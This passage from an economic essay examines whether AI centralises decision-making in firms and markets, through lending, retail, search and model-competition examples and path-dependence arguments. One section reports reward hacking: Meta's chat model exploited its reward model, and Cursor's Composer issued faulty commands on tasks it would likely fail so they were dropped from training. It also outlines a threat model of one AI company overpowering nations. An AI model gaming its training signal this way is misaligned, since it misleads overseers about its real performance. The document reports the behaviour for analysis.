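AI makes local knowledge transferable. It makes written records easier to search, can learn an expert's working habits from transcripts, and finds patterns in data that no person could have listed. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the first proposition applies again and a high λ favours the centre.

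The switch is abrupt because the model treats local knowledge as either impossible to transfer or fully transferable. In a real café, till records may show software that rainy Tuesdays are slow, but not that the cook is about to resign. The model's managers also can't coordinate through prices, the means Hayek described, or through a contract between themselves. If they could, moving decisions to headquarters would bring less benefit.

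### How many units headquarters can handle

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Simon's obstacle. Headquarters now faces N managers but can process the affairs of only K of them in time to act. If the managers are alike, the third proposition gives the condition

central ownership yields a higher surplus if λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two cafés and a headquarters that can handle both, this reduces to the earlier threshold of 1.6 at α = 0.2. If headquarters can handle only one, the threshold doubles to 3.2. The middle column of the table gives the published condition for a chain of 100 cafés with the same α.

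| Cafés headquarters can handle | λ must exceed | If the other cafés keep their ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.02 | 2.02 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If coordination makes effort 50% more valuable (λ = 1.5), centralisation is guaranteed to do better once headquarters can handle 81 of the 100 cafés. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, because a model can process hundreds or thousands of pages at once, look up relevant records in large databases and do so again whenever conditions change.

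However, the published condition overstates how much capacity matters. It assumes that a café that headquarters owns but has no time for contributes nothing when headquarters and the café's manager work together, although a neglected café would presumably still sell coffee. If such cafés keep their ordinary value and miss only the gain from coordination, the threshold becomes 1 + (N/K) × α × (N + 1)/(N − 1), as in the last column, and 41 cafés are enough. AI still favours centralisation in this version, but the limit on human capacity protected local managers less than the published condition implies.

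It is also unclear whether executives or software do the processing at headquarters. Software raises K, but an executive can think about no more cafés than before. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI in organisations, distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which depends on who has the information and the practical ability to shape the decision. If a model summarises the records of 100 cafés and executives see the summary, formal authority has moved from the managers to headquarters, but real authority may have moved on to the software. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory predicts the shift to headquarters. Whether real authority then shifts to the software depends on whether executives can still check the model's output, as with the nominal review of loans.

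### More surplus for whom

All three propositions compare economic surplus, the value produced minus the cost of producing it. They give sufficient conditions for one form of ownership to produce a higher surplus, but they do not predict what firms will do. An arrangement with a higher surplus is also not necessarily good for everyone in it.

An earlier paper shows how far apart the two can be. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, describe a wholesaler and a retailer whose joint revenue is the square root of the product of their efforts. Each bears a cost of half the square of its own effort. While the retailer alone understands local customers, the two split the revenue equally. Once the wholesaler's software understands the customers as well, the wholesaler can hire the retailer for the cost of the retailer's time.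 Multiplying the results by 32 gives whole numbers:

| | Retailer has essential knowledge | Wholesaler has it too |
|---|---|---|
| Total surplus | 6 | 8 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 3 | 8 |
| Retailer's surplus | 3 | 0 |

Total surplus rises by a third, but the retailer works twice as hard and loses its entire share. Local knowledge was useful in production and was also the retailer's only source of bargaining power.

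Brynjolfsson and Hitzig go beyond their propositions when they conclude that transformative AI, meaning AI able to do all human cognitive work, would bring significantly more centralisation. This forecast also assumes that such AI arrives, that it makes most local knowledge transferable, and that λ is large compared with α in much of the economy. They do not estimate either parameter.

### What older information technology did

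Their evidence comes mostly from American retailing. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system run from headquarters to forecast customer traffic and tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 another system was generating each shop's restocking orders, and managers at headquarters chose what each shop would sell.

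Retail sales also became more concentrated. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. The four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research which found that firms that invested more in information technology grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

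Mrs. Fields and Walmart are direct examples of decision rights moving to headquarters as data did, but two well-known successes are little evidence of how often this happens. Market share is weaker evidence for the theory, because a large chain can leave many decisions to its shop managers. Brynjolfsson and Benzell's account of Independence, Iowa, suggests that a chain can gain market share and centralize decisions at the same time. Walmart sold $10 million of goods there in 1985, its first full year, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. Over the next four years, a dozen local businesses closed, and each owner had decided what to stock. Still, customers may have preferred Walmart mainly for its prices, and a big shop with an independent manager might have forced the same businesses to close.

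Walmart's systems handled sales and stock figures, which were already easy to count. They show that headquarters may take over decisions once knowledge becomes data, but they do not show that AI can turn the remaining tacit knowledge into data. A 2014 study by Bloom and colleagues, cited in Farach's *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), found that information technology tended to decentralise firms, while communication technology centralised them. AI plausibly does both jobs, since it can answer a shop manager's questions on the spot and report the shop's activity to headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves caution that past trends need not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

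### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts that AI could centralise power in this way but argues that the opposite is equally possible. A café chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge of its own, about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out many local decisions. AI could let a café owner forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. In the model, this raises α. If the owner can realise 60% of the value alone instead of 20%, the threshold for λ with two cafés rises from 1.6 to 2.8.

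Goldfarb adds that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. In an innovation challenge Goldfarb cites, individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. Platforms such as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify also give small sellers payments, logistics and analysis while leaving business decisions to them. AI may spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI.

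Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for the first point, noting that the logic can favour local ownership if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, although a high λ and a low α would still favour the centre. The disagreement is largely about the values of λ and α, which nobody has measured. Mrs. Fields complicates Goldfarb's argument because its software carried expertise out to the shops as instructions that managers had to follow, and receiving knowledge gives people authority only if they are free to ignore it.

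Platforms are a mixed case for similar reasons. A seller on Amazon decides what to sell, but Amazon decides how shoppers find it. Widespread use is also different from widespread control, since one company can change a model overnight even if a hundred million people use it. Goldfarb recognises this and makes the argument conditional on competition between several models and on rules that permit open models. Goldfarb also warns that dispersed capability has its own dangers, including cyberattacks.

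Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat such companies as a sign of centralisation, while Goldfarb treats them as a possible case of radical decentralisation. One person would decide everything inside each company, but an economy with 10,000 such companies might spread decisions more widely than one with a few giant firms.

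### Forces that could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several limits on their argument. People still read faces and handle objects well, and they often cope better than AI with rare cases on which there is little data, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. Physical distance is a more lasting limit. A signal takes several minutes to reach Mars even when the planet is close, so a rover there has to act by itself, and trading software gains from running close to the exchange. But the local decision-maker in these cases is another machine, which may follow rules that headquarters wrote, so distance doesn't preserve local people's authority.

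Law and people's preferences can limit centralisation even where it might be more efficient. Licensing rules require pilots and doctors to take part in certain decisions, and competition law can block a merger that would have cut costs. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to have an advantage in periods of turbulence or innovation, when responding quickly to local news is worth more, and they do not assume that centralisation will rise steadily.

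Some of Hayek's admirers object that AI cannot collect the relevant knowledge because much of it doesn't exist until people act. An essay from the Cosmos Institute, an AI and philosophy non-profit, argues that people's expectations shape the economy and shift when a planner intervenes. A reader replied that this may rule out a fully planned economy but not one far more centralised than today's. The reply seems right, and it applies more strongly to a company, because headquarters needs to know only enough to run the business more profitably without its managers' judgement than with it.

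### Firms after adopting AI

The best data on how company structure has changed since AI adoption are about management layers. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses online CVs to infer the number of layers in more than 3,100 American public companies from 2016 to 2023. Companies that increased their use of AI, as measured by their job advertisements, had fewer layers afterwards. The result is statistically weak (significant only at the 10% level), partly because the number of layers in a company changes little over so few years.

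Even clear evidence that AI makes companies flatter would not show whether decisions move up or down. Ewens and Giroud give two theoretical reasons to expect fewer layers of management. AI may help workers solve problems they used to pass upward, which moves decisions down, or it may let top managers process more information and delegate less, which moves decisions up.

Flattening also has limits if some decisions still need a manager's attention. In Farach's model, a manager who spends 10% of the working day on each subordinate can supervise ten people. AI reduces the routine part of that time. If each person still requires 2% of the manager's day for consequential decisions that nobody can easily try out first, the team can never exceed 50 people. Without such a minimum, it can grow indefinitely. Farach assumes these minimums rather than measuring them. A firm could also lower them by letting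 managers approve decisions with little real review.

Reports from 2026 suggest that the trend toward flatter hierarchies is real, but Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, calls it "far from mainstream". Goldman reports that 41% of the 15,000 professionals in a Korn Ferry survey said their companies had cut management layers in the previous year, though the figure doesn't show how many of the cuts were due to AI. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive said that most of those who left were "measurers", a group that includes middle managers but also lawyers and internal auditors. A company that removes auditors loses some of the people who could have checked decisions made at the top.

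The evidence on firm size is divided. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the top 5% of American public companies by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, although larger adopters used it less per employee. The study did not cover small private firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimated that areas with high exposure to AI gained about 410,000 additional firms in the two years after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of all firms founded nationwide. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and fewer large ones started up. This second result supports Goldfarb's view, since every founder gains decisions to make, but it doesn't show how many of these firms will survive or what share of sales they will win.

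Direct evidence on managers' autonomy is scarcer still. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) predicts on theoretical grounds that as a company's AI systems and data accumulate, decisions will become more centralised and most jobs will lose autonomy, except those that involve managing the AI. Comparing companies with and without AI would not confirm this. According to a model described by Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, companies that are already centralised are more likely to automate divisions facing uncertainty, because this makes executives less dependent on middle managers' knowledge. AI and centralisation would then appear together even if AI had not caused the centralisation. A better test would follow the same shops or branches over several years and record which prices, orders and loans their managers could settle without permission before and after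 AI was introduced.

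## Scale feedback and when the leading system pulls away

Forty banks could each move their lending decisions to head office, let software make most of them, and still use forty different systems. Shu and Wei expect the banks to converge on one system because of scale feedback, in which heavier use makes a system better and a better system attracts more use. If the effect is strong enough, a small early lead can bring most of an industry's decisions to a single system without anyone planning it.

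### The concentration proposition

Shu and Wei assume that organisations send more tasks to whichever person or system offers more "utility", which they define as

utility = quality / cost + η × complementarity

Complementarity is how well an organisation's other software, staff and procedures fit the system, and η (eta) is the weight it carries. Both quality and complementarity rise with use. For quality, the equation is

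quality next period = quality now + ψ × current share of tasks

where ψ (psi) is a positive number. The concentration proposition states that tasks will gather at the system with the highest sustained utility, provided that routing follows "a softmax or increasing function" of utility. Softmax is a standard rule for turning scores into shares, and it depends on the difference between the scores.

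Two lending models with equal costs are enough to test this. Let each model's score, which stands for its utility as a whole, rise every month by k times its share of applications. The parameter k is then the improvement a model would make in a month if it handled every application. Under softmax,

leader's share = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and β (beta) measures how strongly customers react to it. If k is 0.1 and β is 4, a 60/40 split corresponds to a lead of about 0.10 points. In the first month the leader gains 0.06 points and its rival 0.04, which widens the lead to 0.12 and raises the leader's share to 62%. After ten months the share is about 90%, and it keeps rising toward 100%. Any lead grows in this way, however small, because the model with more applications always gains more.

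If customers divide applications in proportion to the scores, scores of 6 and 4 give a 60/40 split. A month later the scores are 6.06 and 4.04, and the split is still 60/40. It never changes, because both scores always grow by the same percentage. Proportional routing is an increasing function of score, so the proposition is false as stated. Shu and Wei also describe this rule in the proposition's opening words, where tasks go to nodes "in proportion to realized utility". Other increasing functions reverse the result. If shares are proportional to the square roots of the scores, a model that starts with 60% falls back toward half.

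When costs are equal, concentration therefore requires customers to respond more than proportionally to differences in score, so that a model scoring 10% higher than its rival wins more than 10% more applications. Unequal costs can produce concentration even under proportional routing. The formula divides quality by cost, so a cheaper model gains more utility from each improvement and would slowly take over.

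### When an early lead lasts

The equation for quality has no term for decay, so anything a system has ever learned from its users stays useful. In practice, old loan applications describe an economy that has changed, and a new generation of models can make years of adjustment to the previous one worthless. Let each model lose a fraction d of its score every month:

score next month = (1 − d) × score now + k × current share of tasks

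When the lead is small, the gap between the two models' shares under softmax is roughly β × lead / 2. Feedback then adds about kβ/2 times the lead each month, while obsolescence removes d times the lead. An early lead persists only if

kβ > 2d

When k is 0.1 and β is 4, the left side is 0.4 and the dividing line is a monthly loss of 20%. Each case in the table starts from a 60/40 split.

| How customers choose | Score lost each month | Leader's share after 10 months | Leader's share in the long run |
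|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to score | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Softmax | 0% | 90% | Approaches 100% |
| Softmax | 10% | 73% | 98% |
| Softmax | 30% | 53% | 50% |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured k, β and d for lending software. The even split in the last row depends on the two models being identical apart from their early luck. A developer with permanently better researchers would keep some lead no matter how quickly the old advantages faded.

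Even at 98%, the leader in the third row can be overtaken. Its lead settles at about 0.96 points, so a rival that releases a new model worth one point moves in front, and the feedback then favours the rival. A market can be very concentrated at any given moment and still change leaders often if new releases bring improvements that are large compared with what a system learns from its users.

### What more data does for a search engine

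The best measurements of data feedback come from web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market and critics have long argued that its data keep it there. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how results for new queries improve as more people search for them. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click. Each doubling of the number of searches raises this rate by about the same amount. If Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

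In the two-model example, softmax alone is not enough to cause concentration once returns diminish. If a model's score is a constant a times the logarithm of all the applications it has ever handled, softmax gives each model a share proportional to its past total raised to the power aβ. When aβ is 0.5, a model that has handled four times as many applications as its rival receives only twice as many new ones, so its relative lead shrinks. The leader pulls away only if aβ is greater than 1.

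Allcott and colleagues also tested how customers react to worse results, which matters as much as the returns to data. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users and offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For a random part of this group, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's unpaid results. The participants rated the results as worse, and Bing's share of them fell by 3.4 percentage points. That fall is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

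Because returns and reactions are both weak, feedback adds only about 1% to any change in market share in Allcott and colleagues' simulations. A policy that directly shifted ten points of the market would shift about 10.1 in the end. The market would tip only if each point gained brought in at least one more. In the simulations, forcing Google to share its data with Bing left Google's share of the American desktop market unchanged at 88.9%.

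Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, because the estimates rest on strong assumptions and on new queries, which seldom become as popular as established ones. But even when they assumed the strongest customer response their data allowed, the simulated effects stayed small. Google's share also shows that a market can be highly concentrated when data feedback is weak. Many users prefer Google, and others have never tried Bing and underestimate it. If users were fully attentive, had correct beliefs and faced no switching costs, Bing's share would rise only from 11% to 24%.

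*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that competition pushes the price of information toward zero because anyone can copy it easily, so most of its value goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale. The paper sees no natural limit to the resulting concentration, since any two holders of information are worth more together than apart. The findings on search show a fairly tight limit for search data, as combining the two largest American collections appears to add 1.3 percentage points of clicks. But the paper's argument also covers research, journalism and trade secrets, and a single secret manufacturing process may be worth more than data on a billion clicks.

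### Language models that learn from their users

Developers of language models have started to build the feedback loop deliberately. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using conversations with millions of people. Meta compared each of eight public releases with the previous version in a week-long randomised test. Seven releases raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% on a measure of how much their users engaged with them.

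The eighth case shows how the loop can fail. Meta trained its chat model using a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer. For the twelfth version, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on public conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. The chat model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta afterwards treated any preference rate above 65% on either set as a warning.

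In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a faster feedback loop at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's program, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned ways to cheat. For example, Cursor originally discarded training examples with faulty commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jai report that in Cursor's tool for completing code as people type, a model trained on users' choices made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

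Both companies were describing their own products, but randomised tests make it likely that the improvements were real. The tests are weaker evidence that size brings an advantage, because neither company tested whether twice as many users would have produced a better model, and Meta changed its training methods as well as its data. However, Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches, which would handicap a company with few users. Nie and colleagues also found user behaviour noisy, so they relied mainly on the judgements of trained annotators. A small rival can partly make up for having fewer users by paying for annotators.

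User data can help a challenger too. Cursor had users before it had a model as good as those of the largest AI companies, and it used their data to improve its own model. When application companies can learn from their customers this way, scale feedback may strengthen several specialists and leave no single model in the lead.

### Feedback through AI research

A company can also use its model to help build the next one. This feedback does not depend on market share, because the model can do research inside the company even if no one outside can buy it. We can therefore learn little about how strong this feedback is from evidence on search engines.

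Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that using AI to speed up AI research could widen the small gaps between leading companies. When Cotra wrote in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same few months will contain much more progress. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have a vastly more powerful system than anyone else. If that company were Anthropic, society could have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", because other companies' AI might be no defence against it.

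A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the leader is three months ahead:

- If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is 19% more capable.
- If it doubles every six months, the difference is 41%.
- If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable.

In the second case, the pace of progress doubles, which is roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic on well-defined tasks. On that evidence, the effect has begun but is still far from the third case.

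The calculation assumes that the follower stays three months behind, but the delay could be longer or shorter. It might grow if the leader stopped releasing its best models, because they would be harder to imitate. But Vincent and colleagues note that AI companies train on the output of their rivals' leading models, which lets a follower skip some of the work. Shortages of computing power and slow experiments could hold back both companies.

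The eightfold difference in capability is also temporary if progress eventually slows, because the follower reaches the same level three months after the leader. Cotra worries about what the leader could do in the meantime, such as developing advanced weapons or making the police and the military dependent on its systems. A short lead is dangerous only if the company can use it to gain something that rivals cannot take back when they catch up, which is harder to establish than the lead itself.

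### Competition between models in 2026

The 2026 studies describe a market with several strong competitors, where the leader depends on the test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than a thousand expert-checked legal questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly the best at multiple choice, with 90.5% correct. When the models had to write their own answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.451 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini scored 0.447. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led on a mixture of fairly easy tests, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on a harder one. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

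Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, were close behind proprietary models on some measures. They averaged 71.6% on the Colombian multiple-choice questions, compared with 80.4% for proprietary models. The best open model, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, reached 85.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. But its written answers scored only 0.389, so multiple-choice tests may overstate open models' abilities. Vincent and colleagues add that open models may do little to spread power if the best proprietary ones stay ahead, or if only companies with a lot of capital can profit from the open ones.

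Chen estimates that the cost of a given amount of frontier capability fell about 14-fold between 2024 and 2026. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent tests a programming task cost an average of $0.44 with Cursor's Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. On Cursor's own benchmark, the two scored 63.2% and 64.8%, respectively.

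These figures show a weakness in Shu and Wei's utility formula. Quality divided by cost is about nine times higher for Composer, so under proportional routing it should receive 90% of the work. But if a failed task costs a company $500 and the 1.6-point difference carries over to the company's own tasks, the more expensive model prevents an average of $8 in losses per task for an extra $3.70. The market can then support both models, because customers with a lot to lose have a reason to pay for the better one while others take the cheaper one.

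Automatic routing could remove some of this variety. Chen gave a small language model a description of each available model's strengths and asked it to pick the best one for each question. It sent every question to the model with the highest average score. Its choices correspond to a very large β, under which a model with even a tiny lead gets every task. The same rule would send every task to a new leader as soon as it moved ahead, so it increases the leader's share without making its position more secure.

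Similar quality does not guarantee similar market shares, however. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the median user of Google's Chrome browser would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, yet almost nine in ten American desktop users choose Google. A company that regularly tests AI models may find it easier to switch between them than between search engines, but most people do not test them.

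### Algorithmic monoculture

Competition between suppliers also does not guarantee that their customers will make different mistakes. In an "algorithmic monoculture", separate institutions rely on the same model, or on very similar ones, and therefore repeat its errors. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators who make more random mistakes.

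If three banks each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one such applicant in 1,000. If they use the same model, all three refuse the same one in ten, although no bank has become less accurate. Those applicants are no better off than if there were a single lender. This can happen while each bank keeps its decision rights and without any supplier intending it.

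Using different models reduces the problem less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Competition on quality may therefore push suppliers toward the same mistakes.

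Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Twenty employers used randomly chosen language models to rank the applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview at all, compared with an expected 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently at random. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. The people hired got jobs they liked better when employers all used the same model, because the same few people received most of the offers and could choose between them. Employers did best when they used the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their similarity. So an employer that looks only at its own results has little reason to pick an unusual model.

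How much of this similarity is excessive depends on the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two students who both miss the hardest questions in an exam need not have copied from each other. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the correlation between models shrank or disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method classifies the questions they all miss as hard and fails to detect the monoculture. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explained the correlation among the leading models. The critique is notable because Raghavan helped to found this line of research and Garg co-authored the study with Kim.

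Three refusals are just as bad for the applicant whether the models share a blind spot or the case is difficult for every model, but the remedies differ. A bank can avoid a blind spot that particular models share by choosing a different model, but when a case is hard for all of them, it needs more information or a person to assess the case.

Taking a vote among models also helps less than it would if they erred independently. In the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of only 2.3%, so a company that tests its models two at a time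 will underestimate how often they all fail together.

A simple formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of numbers. If N forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ (rho), they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents that ran on the same model, which makes ten of them worth about 1.4. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Three such models from three companies are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. On the five-seat credit committee described earlier, two AI members could vote almost as one even if the bank had bought them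 from different suppliers.

A bank that wants a real second opinion therefore has to measure how models err rather than rely on their brands. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) added a checker from a different model family to a fact-checking system and found no reduction in shared errors. Two models from different families made more similar mistakes than two from the same family. Choosing models by measured differences works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with equally capable groups and found that the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100 questions, came on a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5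 more questions per 100. A lender could use such disagreement to send those cases to a person. But the diverse groups still agreed on a wrong answer to about 43 questions in 100, and a reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have had no warning of those errors.

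## Path dependence and the cost of taking decisions back

Path dependence is the way earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, so that a provisional choice can become hard to undo. Shu and Wei use it to explain why decisions that have moved to an AI system tend to stay there. For example, if a bank discovers that its lending model makes serious errors, its options depend partly on choices it made years earlier, when it may have thought of the model as a trial.

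### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model of path dependence comes from the economist Brian Arthur. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may then fail to dislodge it. In his model, two technologies, A and B, each become more valuable as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

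Suppose the adopters are banks choosing between two lending systems, A and B. Each bank that already uses a system makes it worth $1,000 a year more to the next bank that chooses it, perhaps because more people know how to run it. Household lenders prefer A by $4,500 a year, and business lenders prefer B by $9,500. At first every bank follows its own preference, so the lead passes back and forth at random. If B ever gets five banks ahead, household lenders start choosing it too, and every bank after that chooses B. Business lenders start choosing A only if it gets ten banks ahead.

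chance that A wins = B's required lead / (A's required lead + B's required lead) = 5 / (10 + 5) = 1/3

On average, 50 banks will have chosen before one system shuts out the other. Someone who knew every bank's preferences could work out these odds but not the winner, which depends on the order in which the banks arrive. (Both Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and a later summary, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, print the odds the wrong way round.)

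The winner can also be the worse system. Suppose all banks have the same preferences. System A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with each adoption, while system B is worth 9 and gains 3. The first bank picks A, and so does every bank after it. After ten adoptions A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 39. No bank has made a mistake, and none could gain by switching to B on its own.

Arthur assumes that adopters never reconsider and that nobody owns the technologies. AI suppliers do own their models, so the owner of B could cut its price to win the early banks and recover the money later. Arthur also found that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption level off.

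### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes arranged the keys around 1870 to stop the type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and engineers soon found ways around the jamming. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David gives three reasons. A typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its layout, each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout more attractive to the next buyer, and retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could easily change their keyboards, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

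David believed that the market had chosen the wrong keyboard layout. As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) went back to the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The blog post *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021) describes a later laboratory test in which Hossain and Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product.

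The broader objection is that persistence alone does not show that anything has gone wrong. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three situations, which they call first-, second- and third-degree path dependence. For a bank that has used the same lending model for ten years, they would be:

- **No loss.** The bank had two equally good models to choose from and happened to buy this one.
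- **An unforeseeable loss.** Another model turned out better, but nobody could have known that when the bank chose.
- **An avoidable loss.** People knew of a better option, the bank could have reached it, and the gain would have exceeded the full cost of moving. The bank stayed where it was.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only avoidable losses as inefficient lock-in. To demonstrate it, a researcher would need evidence that ten years of continued use does not provide: a fair comparison with the alternative, a record of what the decision-makers knew at the time, and an estimate of the full cost of switching, including the cost of getting everyone to switch together.

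This standard is right for claims about waste, although it is hard to meet because almost any obstacle to switching can count as a cost. But an efficient arrangement can still concentrate power. If a bank would gain $3 million by taking its lending decisions back from a model but would have to spend $5 million rebuilding its staff, leaving them with the model is efficient. The bank has still lost the practical ability to decide for itself, and its borrowers cannot appeal to anyone able to assess their case.

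### Changing the supplier and ending the delegation

A bank can become locked in to a supplier or to delegation itself. If its software accepts scores from any lending model, it may be able to replace its model in a day, but it may have no one left who can assess a loan without one. Another bank might have kept its assessors but stored its data in a format that only one supplier's software can read. That bank could go back to human decisions more easily than it could change supplier.

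Shu and Wei do not separate the two. They write the growth of complementarity, or fit, as

fit next period = fit now + δ × current share of tasks

where δ (delta) is a positive number. When a bank adopts a common format for scores, every application that one model handles also helps the bank's procedures fit rival models. It does nothing for the fit of a human assessor. The bank becomes less dependent on its supplier and more dependent on AI, so lively competition between suppliers is poor evidence that organisations could take their decisions back.

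Dependence on AI builds up in several ways, usually starting with changes to everyday work. Shu and Wei mention dashboards that display the model's outputs and other software designed for machine-generated inputs. At a bank, the loan application form may shrink to the fields the model uses, so nobody asks a café owner why takings fell. A returning human assessor would then find too little information in the file to assess the application. The bank can easily redesign the form, but it can't easily recover the missing information about loans it has already made.

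Banks then cut staff for the cost reasons described earlier, and these cuts are harder to reverse when many banks make them at once. A bank that dismisses its credit assessors can later hire from its competitors, but if all forty banks have dismissed theirs, there is hardly anyone to hire. Each bank would prefer that another paid to train new assessors. David noted the same problem with typing, which employers had little incentive to teach because typists could take the skill to another firm.

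Exception procedures decay because nobody uses them. A bank may keep a rule that lets an employee suspend its lending model and decide a case by hand. If nobody uses the rule for three years, the people it names may have left, their access to the system may have expired, and the remaining staff may not know whether the payment software accepts a loan without a score. An auditor who read only the policy manual would conclude that the bank could still take decisions back from the model.

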